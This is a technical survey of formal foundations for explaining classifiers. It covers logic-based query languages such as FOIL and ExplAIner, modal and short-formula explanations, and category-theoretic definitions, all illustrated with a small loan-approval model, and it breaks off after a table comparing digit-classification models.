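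Fanale derives this shortfall and gives an example where unequal $\pi$ breaks symmetry. In the model $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, both features have a Shapley value of 1 at the input $(1,2)$. If $\pi$ is a Gaussian of width 1, the new method gives about 0.12 and 0.38. Fanale acknowledges that changing the width does not recover Kernel SHAP at one extreme and LIME at the other. The new method therefore doesn't contain the older methods as special cases, although the template includes them.

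### Do the free slots leave anything to say?

With no limits on its weights, Deng and colleagues' formula could produce any attribution. For the loan applicant, suitable weights on the single term $ab$ would give $(0,0,1)$. The formula is informative when a method fixes its weights before seeing the model, as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients do. Some of the $\alpha\beta$-rule's weights depend on the network's parameters and activations, so writing the rule in this form explains much less.

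Deng and colleagues argue that a system covering more methods is more likely to capture what matters in attribution. The number of methods covered is weak evidence of that, because a looser form also covers more methods. Their three principles are a better argument, because they allow the form to rule methods out.

Han and colleagues use the valid loss and the recovery test to restrict what can fill the slots. They also use the slots to design methods. For example, adding a penalty on the number of non-zero slopes to SmoothGrad's loss defines a sparse version that highlights only a few features.

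Taimeskhanov and Garreau see the freedom to choose measures as an advantage because one can search for those that score best on a test. They try this with recall, the share of truly important features whose scores exceed a threshold. For a linear model, one can get perfect recall by giving every feature the same score, namely the model's output at a point where that output is large. They acknowledge that such degenerate solutions exist, so the value of a flexible form depends on the choice of test.

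Fanale claims two advances, the particular method and the exact results about its errors. It doesn't claim that writing methods as weighted integrals is new, and it concedes that Gevaert and Saeys's framework for removal methods is more general. The $1/d$ rule shows what a shared form can contribute, because it predicts the missing third in the loan example before anyone runs the method.

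## Can explanations be written as queries in a logic?

The formulas for attribution return one number per feature, so they cannot return an answer such as "income and collateral were enough for approval", which rule-based methods produce. Researchers usually design a separate algorithm for each kind of rule. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, instead proposed a declarative language in which the user defines what counts as an explanation and a program searches for one. Databases have long worked this way; an SQL query describes the rows the user wants, and the software finds them.

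One example is a bank model with seven yes-or-no features. An analyst asks whether the model could accept someone who is married and has no children, and the system answers yes. The analyst doesn't need to specify how to search the 128 possible applicants. A logic also gives every query an exact meaning, so people can prove which explanations the language can express and how much computation those explanations need.

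### Applicants with blanks

These languages treat an explanation as a partial instance, which is an input with some features left blank. In the loan model, a partial instance is a triple such as $(1,1,\bot)$, which describes an applicant with income and collateral and leaves the guarantor blank. There are 27 partial instances, and eight have no blanks. Filling in every blank gives a completion, so $(1,1,\bot)$ has the completions $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. We write $e \subseteq e'$, and say that $e'$ subsumes $e$, if filling in zero or more blanks in $e$ gives $e'$.

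In this notation, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of the applicant's feature values whose completions all get the same prediction as the applicant. The approved applicant $(1,1,1)$ has two, $(1,1,\bot)$ and $(1,\bot,1)$, which stand for {income, collateral} and {income, guarantor}. Income alone isn't enough, because the bank rejects $(1,0,0)$.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that someone could change to get a different prediction. One is {income}, since the bank rejects $(0,1,1)$. The other is {collateral, guarantor}, since losing both leads to rejection but losing only one doesn't.

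Neither definition requires choosing between zeros, random rows and conditional averages to fill in missing features, because both consider every completion. However, they give a bizarre completion as much weight as a common one. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) studies a looser version, in which only a chosen share of the completions must keep the prediction. Income alone passes at a threshold of 75%, because the bank approves three of the four possible applicants who have it.

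Several other notions use the same ingredients:

| Notion | Definition | Answer for $(1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | The nearest input with a different prediction | $(0,1,1)$ |
| Maximum change allowed | The farthest input with the same prediction | $(1,1,0)$ or $(1,0,1)$ |
| Necessary feature | In every abductive explanation | Income |
| Relevant feature | In at least one abductive explanation | All three |

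Distance here is the number of features that differ, so the first row is one way to define a counterfactual explanation. (Relevance in this sense can conflict with Shapley values.)

### Each family determines the other

The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. In the loan model, the contrastive explanations are {income} and {collateral, guarantor}. A set that shares a feature with both must contain income and either collateral or guarantor, so the abductive explanations are {income, collateral} and {income, guarantor}. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a feature with both abductive explanations are {income} and {collateral, guarantor}, because a set without income needs both of the other features.

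If a set of features $X$ guarantees the prediction, no change outside $X$ can alter it, so every contrastive explanation must overlap with $X$. If $X$ doesn't guarantee the prediction, some change outside $X$ alters it, and the changed features include a contrastive explanation that doesn't overlap with $X$. The minimal sets that guarantee the prediction are therefore the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation. A similar argument shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that overlap with every set that guarantees the prediction.

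*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality from a known result about inconsistent sets of constraints, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces it to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems. The duality lets a program compute the easier family first and derive the other from it. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for listing all the contrastive explanations, but no such method can exist for the abductive ones because there may be too many to list. Suppose a lender asks for one of two documents in each of ten categories, and an applicant has all twenty. There are ten contrastive explanations, one for each pair of documents, but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ abductive ones.

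"Contrastive" has a second meaning in this literature. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use it for answers to "Why P but not Q?", which they find by computing causes for P and Q and comparing them. Their framework includes the version of the contrastive explanations above that uses the fewest features.

### FOIL

The language in the 2021 paper is FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic. It has two basic predicates. $\mathrm{Pos}(x)$ is true if $x$ has no blanks and the model's prediction for it is 1, and $x \subseteq y$ has the meaning given above. Users combine these with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all", where the last two range over partial instances. For example,

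$$\mathrm{Full}(x) = \forall y\,(x \subseteq y \to y \subseteq x)$$

is true when $x$ has no blanks left to fill, and

$$\mathrm{AllPos}(x) = \forall y\,\big((x \subseteq y \land \mathrm{Full}(y)) \to \mathrm{Pos}(y)\big)$$

is true when the model approves every completion of $x$. For an approved applicant $x$, the abductive explanations are the $y$ that satisfy

$$y \subseteq x \;\land\; \mathrm{AllPos}(y) \;\land\; \neg\exists z\,\big(z \subset y \land \mathrm{AllPos}(z)\big),$$

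where $z \subset y$ means that $z$ has extra blanks but otherwise matches $y$. The same formula works for a model with three features or three thousand.

A FOIL query can also test for bias by checking whether any two inputs agree on every unprotected feature but get different predictions. If having a guarantor were a protected characteristic, the loan model would fail this test, because the bank rejects $(1,0,0)$ and approves $(1,0,1)$. Arenas and colleagues point out that this is only one notion of fairness.

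The FOIL prototype ran 60 random queries on 24 decision trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves, and no query took more than 2.5 seconds. But it handled only queries whose quantifiers were all "there is" or all "for all", which are much easier to evaluate than FOIL queries in general.

A harder query is whether someone could fill in an applicant's blanks so that the model approves the applicant and would still approve after any single change. In the loan model the answer is always no, because losing the income leads to rejection. For decision trees in general the question is NP-hard, which means a fast method for answering it could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no one knows such a method.

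The type of model also affects how hard a query is to evaluate. Arenas and colleagues extended the "there is" queries with $\mathrm{Full}$, $\mathrm{AllPos}$ and its negative counterpart. These queries take polynomial time on perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, but some are NP-hard on decision trees, even though decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

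### Two limits of FOIL

*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) found two serious problems with FOIL. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed proofs of both and builds a new language to avoid these problems.

The first problem is that FOIL can't compare sizes. A minimal explanation has no feature that can be dropped, while a minimum explanation has the fewest features of all. If a lender approves anyone with a complete file A or a complete file B, an applicant with every document has two abductive explanations, A and B. Both are minimal, but if A has fewer documents, only A is minimum.

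No FOIL formula can pick out the minimum abductive explanations, even if the model is a decision tree. The proof uses a game in which one player tries to expose a difference between two models and the other tries to hide it. The game has as many rounds as the formula has nested quantifiers. With $k$ rounds, the second player can hide the difference between a file of $3^k$ documents and a file of $3^k+1$. So a formula with five nested quantifiers can't distinguish a pair of files with 243 documents each from a pair with 243 and 244, although B is a minimum explanation only in the first case. Every formula has a fixed number of quantifiers, so it fails on large enough files.

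Minimum explanations are also harder to find than minimal ones. On a decision tree, a program can find a minimal explanation by blanking features one at a time and keeping each blank that preserves the guarantee. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, no polynomial-time method can find a minimum explanation unless P = NP.

FOIL's second problem is that its queries can take a lot of computation to evaluate. Many programs for computing explanations rely on a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. This problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers can solve many large cases quickly. They handle questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that…?". A question of the form "is there an $x$ such that, for every $y$, there is a $z$ such that…?" is like asking whether the first player can force a win in a game. Each extra alternation between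 "there is" and "for every" can make the question harder, and the polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by the number of these alternations.

Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level of this hierarchy, some FOIL query is at least as hard as every problem on that level, even on decision trees. Most complexity theorists believe that the levels are all different. If they are, some FOIL queries need more than a polynomial number of SAT calls in the worst case. In practice, someone could write a short, reasonable-looking query about a small tree and be unable to get an answer in an acceptable time. Some such queries may still be fast, but FOIL's syntax doesn't distinguish them from the slow ones.

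### ExplAIner

The 2026 language, ExplAIner, adds a way to compare sizes and restricts how quantifiers can alternate. It has four predicates:

- $x \subseteq y$, as before;
- $x \preceq y$, which is true if $y$ has at least as many filled-in features as $x$;
- $\mathrm{AllPos}(x)$, which is true if every completion of $x$ gets the prediction 1;
- $\mathrm{AllNeg}(x)$, which is true if every completion gets 0.

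The first two are both needed, because neither can define the other. FOIL's trouble with the two files shows that $\preceq$ can't be defined from the other relation. Conversely, $\preceq$ can't determine whether one partial instance fits inside another, because it treats all partial instances with the same number of blanks alike.

Users build formulas in three layers. The atomic layer allows any formula that uses only $\subseteq$ and $\preceq$, with quantifiers in any order. These formulas don't refer to the model, and a program can evaluate any fixed formula in polynomial time by counting how many features have each pattern of 0s, 1s and blanks.

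The quantified layer adds $\mathrm{AllPos}$ and $\mathrm{AllNeg}$. It allows "there is" over all partial instances, but "for all" only over those with a single filled-in feature. A model with $n$ features has only $2n$ of these, so a program can check them one by one. The top layer combines such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". A user can therefore write "for all" as "there is no exception", but can't put an unrestricted "for all" inside a "there is".

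The result can express the ten notions that Arenas and colleagues consider: weak (not necessarily minimal), minimal and minimum abductive explanations, their three contrastive counterparts, and the four notions in the table above. They write a contrastive explanation as the part of the input that stays fixed, so the loan applicant's two contrastive explanations are $(\bot,1,1)$ and $(1,\bot,\bot)$.

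Two queries about the loan applicant $x = (1,1,1)$ show how this works. The first asks whether $y$ is a minimum abductive explanation:

$$y \subseteq x \;\land\; \mathrm{AllPos}(y) \;\land\; \neg\exists z\,\big(z \subseteq x \land z \prec y \land \mathrm{AllPos}(z)\big).$$

Here $z \prec y$ means that $z$ has fewer filled-in features than $y$. For $y = (1,1,\bot)$, the bank approves both completions, so the first two conditions hold. The candidates for $z$ are $(1,\bot,\bot)$, $(\bot,1,\bot)$, $(\bot,\bot,1)$ and $(\bot,\bot,\bot)$. Each has a completion that the bank rejects, so no such $z$ exists and the answer is yes.

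The second query asks whether a single feature value $y$ is necessary:

$$\mathrm{Single}(y) \;\land\; y \subseteq x \;\land\; \neg\exists z\,\big(z \subseteq x \land \mathrm{AllPos}(z) \land \neg(y \subseteq z)\big).$$

The predicate $\mathrm{Single}$, which the atomic layer can define, holds when exactly one feature is filled in. The query tests whether approval can be guaranteed without using $y$. Income is necessary because no guarantee of approval omits it. Collateral isn't necessary, since $z = (1,\bot,1)$ guarantees approval without it.

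Each of these queries needs one SAT call, for the part that begins with "there is". In general, the number of calls depends only on the query, not on the size of the model. Evaluation belongs to the Boolean hierarchy, the class of problems that can be solved by combining a fixed number of yes-or-no answers to NP questions.

This guarantee holds only if a program can evaluate $\mathrm{AllPos}$ and $\mathrm{AllNeg}$ in polynomial time. For a decision tree, the program can follow every branch that agrees with the filled-in features and check the leaves. The condition also holds for some richer models, including deterministic and decomposable logic circuits. It fails for neural networks in general, assuming P ≠ NP, because a ReLU network can reproduce any propositional formula, and checking $\mathrm{AllNeg}$ would then determine whether the formula is satisfiable. One can still write ExplAIner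 queries about a neural network with Boolean inputs and outputs, but the bound on SAT calls no longer applies.

### Finding explanations instead of checking them

Both queries check a given candidate, and finding one can be harder. Arenas and colleagues give an ExplAIner query whose answers can't be computed with a polynomial number of SAT calls, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

They therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL. A user supplies a condition from the quantified layer and an ordering from the atomic layer that determines which answers are better. For the loan applicant,

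$$\min\big[\,y \subseteq x \land \mathrm{AllPos}(y),\;\prec\,\big]$$

requests a guarantee of approval with as few features as possible. The search has two alternating steps. It asks the solver whether a better answer exists, and if so, builds that answer one feature at a time by asking whether the feature can be 0 and then whether it can be 1. If neither works, the feature stays blank.

On the loan model, the search first finds $(1,1,1)$, the whole applicant. It then finds the better answer $(1,1,\bot)$ and stops when the solver finds nothing better. If the program checks both questions for every feature, this takes 15 SAT calls. With $n$ features and this ordering, it needs at most about $2n^2$ calls, or roughly 20,000 for 100 features. A program that needs only a minimal explanation from a tree could try blanking each feature in turn without a solver, so a general engine may do far more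 work than a specialised algorithm.

In return, users can invent new kinds of explanation without writing a new algorithm. After finding $(1,1,\bot)$, a user can add a condition that excludes it and get $(1,\bot,1)$. A user can also ask for a single explanation that covers two approved applicants. No such explanation exists for $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, because they share only their income. Users can also compare explanations with a different ordering that ignores a chosen feature, such as gender.

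The 2023 paper includes an implementation for decision trees that runs in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. It can't evaluate every query, because one step of the general algorithm takes polynomial time in theory but is far too slow in practice. Arenas and colleagues applied it to trees with 500 leaves that classify handwritten digits. Adding one white pixel changed the prediction for an image of a 3, while inverting every pixel in an image of an 8 left the prediction unchanged. A method that reports only the nearest counterfactual would have missed the second result. The 2026 paper extends the theory beyond trees but reports no new experiments.

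| Language | Minimum abductive explanations? | Cost of a fixed query on decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL with only "there is" | No | Polynomial time |
| FOIL | No | Hard for every level of the hierarchy |
| FOIL with $\preceq$ | Yes | At least as hard as FOIL |
| ExplAIner | Yes | Fixed number of SAT calls to check an answer |
| Opt-FOIL | Yes | Polynomial number of SAT calls to find an answer |

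### A modal logic for classifiers

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, start from the idea that an explanation describes what would stay the same under changes. Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, suits this idea. Their main operator is $[X]\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds for every input that agrees with the current one on the features in $X$. At the loan applicant $(1,1,1)$,

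$$[\{\text{income},\text{collateral}\}]\,\text{approved}$$

is true and $[\{\text{income}\}]\,\text{approved}$ is false. This matches $\mathrm{AllPos}(1,1,\bot)$ and $\mathrm{AllPos}(1,\bot,\bot)$, so the two approaches agree on what it means for some features to guarantee a prediction.

Their example is the loan model with different names. A lender accepts applicants who are employed and either male or property owners. Alice is employed but neither male nor an owner, so the lender rejects her. The abductive explanation is that she is neither male nor an owner. Her gender alone is a contrastive explanation, since changing only that would get her accepted.

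Liu and Lorini allow more than two predictions, and they can exclude impossible inputs. Suppose every loan applicant with an income also has collateral or a guarantor, so $(1,0,0)$ never occurs. If we exclude it, income alone guarantees approval, and {collateral, guarantor} is no longer a contrastive explanation. Defenders of interventional and conditional Shapley values disagreed about whether to include impossible inputs, but here that choice is part of the model's description.

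They also define a counterfactual conditional, "if $\varphi$ were true, $\psi$ would be true", by checking whether $\psi$ holds at the closest inputs where $\varphi$ holds. For the loan applicant, "if the bank had rejected the application, the applicant would have had no income" is true, because the closest rejected applicant is $(0,1,1)$. This expresses the minimum change as a sentence. But the logic has no variables for sets of features, so the full formula for the conditional must list every set, which means over a million sets for 20 features.

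Their complexity results concern whether any classifier could make a formula true, whereas those for FOIL concern whether a given classifier does. The first problem takes polynomial time for a fixed finite set of features, but with an unlimited supply of features it is NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder than NP-complete. Neither result shows which language takes less computation to use on an actual model. A follow-up, *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022), adds a person who knows only some of the classifier's properties, and distinguishes correct explanations from those this person can establish.

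### Formulas as answers

All these languages use logic to state the question, whereas *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) uses it to state the answer. It explains a prediction with the shortest formula that is true of the input and guarantees the same prediction for every input it is true of. For the loan applicant, "income and collateral" is one such formula.

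For ordinary propositional formulas, they prove that a combination of the input's own values is always among the shortest answers, so the explanation resembles a minimum abductive explanation. Deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This is harder than the corresponding problem for decision trees because, when the model can be any formula, even checking whether an explanation guarantees the model's output is difficult.

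Their general definition of a logic needs only a set of inputs, a set of formulas, a rule for the value of each formula on each input, and a measure of complexity. (Category theorists have a more structured definition, called an institution.) Neural networks and polynomials both count as formulas in this sense. One of their examples explains why

$$x^5-2x^4-x^3-5x^2-2x-3$$

is positive at $x=4$. The answer is $x-3$, which is positive at 4 and is a factor of the polynomial, while the other factors are always positive. They also allow approximate answers, and answers in a different language from the model. A small decision tree that imitates a neural network then counts as an explanation, so the definition covers some surrogate methods. It places so few restrictions on the formulas and the measure of complexity, however, that most of the useful results must come from particular cases.

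### Which gaps are proved?

ExplAIner covers only Boolean features and two predictions, which is a choice of scope. Arenas and colleagues list other kinds of features and predictions as future work, and the 2021 prototype already handled numbers in decision trees. If a tree tests whether age is at most 16 or at most 24, and the query mentions 18, these three numbers divide age into four intervals, and only the interval an age falls in matters. A few Boolean features can record that interval. This is exact for a tree, but a neural network doesn't generally have a short list of thresholds for each feature.

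Other languages work with real numbers directly. In first-order logic over the reals, with an extra symbol $f$ for the model, a query can test whether any input within 0.1 of $(1,1,1)$ on each feature has a score below 0.9. For the loan polynomial the answer is yes, because $f(0.9,0.9,0.9) = 0.891$. This logic can also distinguish $a(b+c-bc)$ from the version with $b^2$, which ExplAIner can't, since the two polynomials agree on all eight actual applicants.

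This language treats the model as a black box. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares it with FO(SUM), which describes a network as a weighted graph and lets queries sum the weights. The paper proves that FO(SUM) can express every black-box query that uses only linear constraints, if the network has a fixed number of hidden layers and piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) also describes IFP(SUM), which extends FO(SUM) with recursion.

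Numerical scores are a more complicated case. A FOIL formula is either true or false, so it can't return a Shapley value. It might still be able to compare two features' Shapley values, but the lender with two files rules this out as well. If a document belongs to a file of $n$ and the other file has $p$ documents, its Shapley value with a zero baseline is

$$\frac1n-\frac1{n+p}.$$

Documents in the two files have equal Shapley values if the files are the same size. Otherwise, documents in the smaller file have higher values. A FOIL formula that could compare Shapley values would therefore detect a size difference that, by the game argument, no FOIL formula can detect.

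The argument doesn't apply to ExplAIner, which can compare sizes, and its lack of Shapley values looks like another choice of scope. Arenas and colleagues explained in 2021 that SHAP scores would require counting the approved completions of a partial instance and going through all subsets of the features. They left both out of FOIL to start with a minimal language, and noted that logics with these abilities already exist. SHAP scores can also be tractable to compute, and the 2026 paper cites a proof of this for deterministic and decomposable circuits. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) gives computing a Shapley value and finding a counterfactual as examples of queries that still lack a common language.

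FOIL and ExplAIner can't express explanations of a network's internals because their semantics depend only on the model's predictions. Two networks that compute the same function satisfy exactly the same formulas, so no query in either language can show that one network uses a neuron the other lacks. FO(SUM) doesn't have this limitation because it can refer to individual neurons and weights.

Concepts and prototypes are different, because someone could add a predicate for "this image contains stripes" or "this input is in the training data". Queries about stripes would then have exact answers, but those answers would depend on the procedure used to decide which images contain stripes.

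## Does category theory give a definition that covers every explanation method?

Category theory assumes less about explanations than the query languages in the previous section. It describes processes by their inputs, outputs and connections, without specifying what the inputs and outputs are. Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) used it in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* to propose what they describe as the first formal definition of "explanation", meant to apply to every form of explanation, from rules to heatmaps.

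### Arrows and vocabularies

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Here the objects are mostly types of data, and an arrow $f: X \to Y$ is a process that turns data of type $X$ into data of type $Y$. If $g$ starts where $f$ ends, they compose into an arrow $g \circ f$. Every object also has an arrow that leaves its data unchanged. A functor translates one category into another and preserves composition, so translating two arrows and then composing them gives the same result as composing them and then translating.

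String diagrams show objects as wires and arrows as boxes. In the diagram of the loan model, the collateral and guarantor wires enter an OR box. The OR box's output and the income wire then enter an AND box, which outputs the decision.

For the content of an explanation, Barbiero and colleagues use institutions, which Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed to treat many logics in the same way. An institution has vocabularies, the sentences that people can write in each vocabulary, interpretations that give the symbols a meaning, and a rule for which sentences are true in which interpretations. Changing the vocabulary must not change what is true:

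$$M' \models \rho(e) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \rho(M') \models e.$$

Here $\rho$ translates a sentence $e$ into a new vocabulary and converts an interpretation $M'$ of the new vocabulary into an interpretation of the old one. If $\rho$ turns "income" into the French "revenu", the translated sentence is true in the same situations as the original.

### The 2023 definition

An explainer is an arrow

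$$\eta: X \times P \to Y \times E,$$

which takes an input and some parameters and returns a prediction and an explanation. A second arrow, the optimizer, takes the correct answer, the prediction and the old parameters, and returns new parameters:

$$\nabla: Y^* \times Y \times P \to P.$$

A feedback loop carries the new parameters back to the explainer for the next round. The basic loop discards the explanation, so it doesn't affect training unless $Y$ includes it.

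At this stage all the letters are placeholders. A functor called a translator replaces them with actual data types and functions that run step by step. One translator might turn $X$ into images and $\eta$ into a neural network, while another turns $X$ into loan applications and $\eta$ into a decision tree. If a translator turns $E$ into a set with one element, the system learns but explains nothing.

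An explanation is then either syntactic (a set of sentences in some vocabulary) or semantic (a model of such a set). "Model" here means, as in logic, an interpretation in which all the sentences are true.

For the loan applicant $(1,1,1)$, take a vocabulary with the symbols "income", "collateral", "guarantor" and "approved". One syntactic explanation is the sentence

$$\text{income} \land \text{collateral} \to \text{approved}.$$

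A corresponding semantic explanation assigns "true" to all four symbols. It describes this applicant and makes the sentence true.

### Grad-CAM and LIME in one vocabulary

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap over an image and LIME usually produces a bar chart, but Barbiero and colleagues write both in the same vocabulary, which has one constant for each pixel or feature and a single predicate $R$ for "relevant". A syntactic explanation lists the relevant items, as in $R(\text{income}) \land R(\text{collateral})$. The heatmap or bar chart is a semantic explanation, which gives $R$ its meaning. If there are as many pixels as features, a heatmap can be converted into a bar chart or the reverse. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user study comparing heatmaps with bar charts measures the display, not the explanation's expressive power.

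That is a useful point about displays, but the vocabulary leaves out the numbers. In first-order logic, a predicate is either true or false of each constant, so $R$ can't express degrees of relevance. If every non-zero score counts as relevant, the Shapley values $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ and the locally weighted fit $(\tfrac89,\tfrac29,\tfrac29)$ both become "income, collateral and guarantor are relevant". A vocabulary with real-valued predicates would keep the scores, but it wouldn't record how each method calculated them.

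The framework also yields a taxonomy, based on what an explainer receives:

| Kind of explainer | What it receives, besides its own parameters |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Data |
| Post-hoc | The trained model's inputs, predictions and parameters |
| Model-agnostic | The model's inputs and predictions |
| Model-specific | The model's inputs, predictions and parameters |
| Forward | The model's parameters, with other data |
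| Backward | The gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters, with other data |

These types fit some well-known methods badly. LIME is both post-hoc and model-agnostic, so it must formally receive parameters that it ignores. It also needs to run the model on altered inputs that it chooses, but the model-agnostic type supplies only a list of inputs and predictions. Grad-CAM is one of the paper's examples of a backward method, but it uses the slope of a class score with respect to a layer's activations, not the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters.

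### What does the definition rule out?

Barbiero and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the formalism could cover any known learning process, with or without explanations. But a system in this formalism can't use inputs it hasn't received yet, and a method that samples at random, such as LIME, needs its random numbers as an extra input.

The definition of an explanation rules out almost nothing, because any set of outputs can serve as the sentences of an institution. If each output counts as a sentence and only one vocabulary is allowed, the condition on translations holds automatically, because there is no other vocabulary to translate into.

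The definition also doesn't require an explanation to be correct. "Guarantor $\to$ approved" is false of the bank, which rejects $(0,0,1)$, but an explainer that printed this sentence for every applicant would still qualify. The semantic version doesn't require correctness either. An interpretation in which the applicant has no income and the bank doesn't approve the loan also makes "income $\land$ collateral $\to$ approved" true, so a description of a rejected applicant counts as a semantic explanation of an approval. The definition doesn't link the interpretation to the trained model, whereas FOIL's predicates refer directly to the model's predictions.

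The paper gives definitions and worked examples for particular methods, but no theorems about them. Its claim about the expressive power of Grad-CAM and LIME comes closest to being a theorem.

Barbiero and colleagues defend this generality as the purpose of their work. Earlier definitions called an explanation an answer to a "why" question, extra information about feature relevance, or a description of facts, and sentences with their interpretations can express all of these. They argue that without a formal basis researchers ask ill-posed questions and base taxonomies on personal preference, and that a unified theory is worth the effort of learning abstract mathematics. The defence is reasonable if the aim is a common format, since a grammar of English doesn't identify true sentences either. But this definition hardly rejects anything, while a grammar does reject some strings of words.

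### A theorem about rules

Category theory can yield stronger results when the class of explanations is narrower. *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and explanations that round those degrees to true or false.

Suppose the loan polynomial accepts values between 0 and 1, and we round 0.5 and above up to 1. An applicant with 0.6 for income, 0.6 for collateral and no guarantor gets $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which rounds to a rejection. If we round the features first, the applicant becomes $(1,1,0)$, whom the bank approves. The rule "income and collateral $\to$ approved" therefore contradicts the model. The function $\min(a, \max(b,c))$ matches the polynomial on all eight combinations of 0 and 1, but it avoids this conflict because it gives this applicant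 0.6, which rounds to an approval.

With $\delta$ for rounding, a function is coherent if

$$\delta(f(x)) = \delta\big(f(\delta(x))\big)$$

for every input. Fioravanti and colleagues proved that composing coherent functions gives a coherent function, and that the step from a coherent function to its Boolean rule is a functor. If every layer of a network is coherent, someone can explain each layer with a rule, join the rules, and get a correct rule for the whole network.

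They also proved that any procedure which repairs incoherent functions and leaves coherent ones unchanged must sometimes fail to respect composition. Suppose the repair changes the output of $g$ at a point $p$, and the step before $g$ always outputs $p$. The combined function is constant and therefore coherent, so the repair leaves it unchanged. But repairing the two steps separately and then joining them gives a different output.

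Fioravanti and colleagues avoid this problem by redefining composition in terms of the repaired functions. The guarantee then applies to the repaired network, which may behave differently from the original.

### Models that people can read through their structure

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) ask which models people can understand through their structure, rather than what counts as an explanation. They define a model as a string diagram together with a functor that assigns an actual process to every box. The process may be an ordinary function, a probabilistic process or a quantum process. An interpretation then attaches human terms to as many wires, boxes and values as possible. In the loan diagram, the wire from the OR box to the AND box could mean "has security", and the value 1 on that wire could mean "yes".

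If enough of the parts have a meaning, the diagram supports three kinds of explanation:

- **No influence:** no path leads from income to the "has security" wire, so income can't affect whether the bank counts an applicant as having security.
- **Diagram surgery:** replacing the OR box with an AND box gives a bank that demands both collateral and a guarantor, and this bank rejects $(1,1,0)$. A counterfactual explanation changes only the inputs, whereas surgery can also change the steps inside.
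- **Rewriting:** known equations between boxes can prove an output. Since $\mathrm{OR}(1,c) = 1$ for any $c$, we get $\mathrm{AND}(1,\mathrm{OR}(1,c)) = \mathrm{AND}(1,1) = 1$.

The rewriting argument proves that {income, collateral} guarantees approval, which matches one of the abductive explanations from the previous section. ExplAIner establishes this guarantee from the model's predictions for all completions. The rewriting proof uses the model's structure instead, and also shows why the guarantor makes no difference.

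Linear models, decision trees and causal models suit this approach. Tull and colleagues can also draw transformers as diagrams, but a transformer's internal parts usually have no known meaning, so the diagrams support few useful explanations. Tull and colleagues leave open how to learn models with meaningful structure from data. Their framework therefore gives a reason to build different models, but it doesn't cover every method for explaining existing ones.

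*String Diagrams for Layered Explanations* (2022) uses diagrams to define what an explanation is. A reductive explanation translates a process to a lower level, applies the rules there and translates the result back. A functional explanation goes up a level and back down. The rules always allow adding a reductive detour, so an explanation can have the right shape without being informative.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that compositionality restricts the form of explanations but doesn't separate good ones from bad ones. For example, labelling a box "a mathematical function" is valid but useless. They build on Tull and colleagues' definition by requiring the explanation of each part's place in the structure to agree with the explanation of its behaviour. They also require that each part can be reconstructed from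 its explanation to within a chosen error. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they prefer the shortest.

In the loan model, a person can rebuild the OR box from "either one is enough" but not from "a mathematical function". The formal condition, however, requires only that some reconstruction exists. If we label the OR box "Tuesday" and the AND box "Wednesday", a lookup table can turn those labels back into the right functions. To exclude such labels, the framework would have to fix in advance how people understand the words.

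### Putting the user into the definition

*Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the 2023 framework and Tull and colleagues' account for leaving out the observer and giving no practical measure of interpretability. Giannini is an author of both this paper and the 2023 framework. The paper describes an observer by the translations between data types that the observer accepts and by a complexity score for each building block of a model. Model $B$ explains model $A$ at level $\varepsilon$ if $B$ is no more complex than $A$ and, after translation, their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average.

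For an observer who counts logical connectives, "income and collateral" explains the loan model at level $\tfrac18$, because it is wrong about only one of the eight applicants, $(1,0,1)$, and has one connective instead of two. "Income" alone is also wrong about one applicant, $(1,0,0)$, and has no connectives.

The theory concerns equivariant operators, for which transforming the input changes the output in a predictable way. For example, swapping collateral and guarantor never changes the bank's decision. "Income and collateral" lacks this symmetry because it gives different answers for $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Colombini and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a lower bound on the error of any surrogate that lacks the original model's symmetries.

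They tested the framework on handwritten digits. One of their models takes 170 small patches from training images, compares each with every position in a new image, and combines the best matches.

| Model | Parameters | Nonlinear operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 228,010 | 37,578 | 97.8% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 31,810 | 50 | 96.3% |
| Patch-matching model | 1,710 | 180 | 95.3% |

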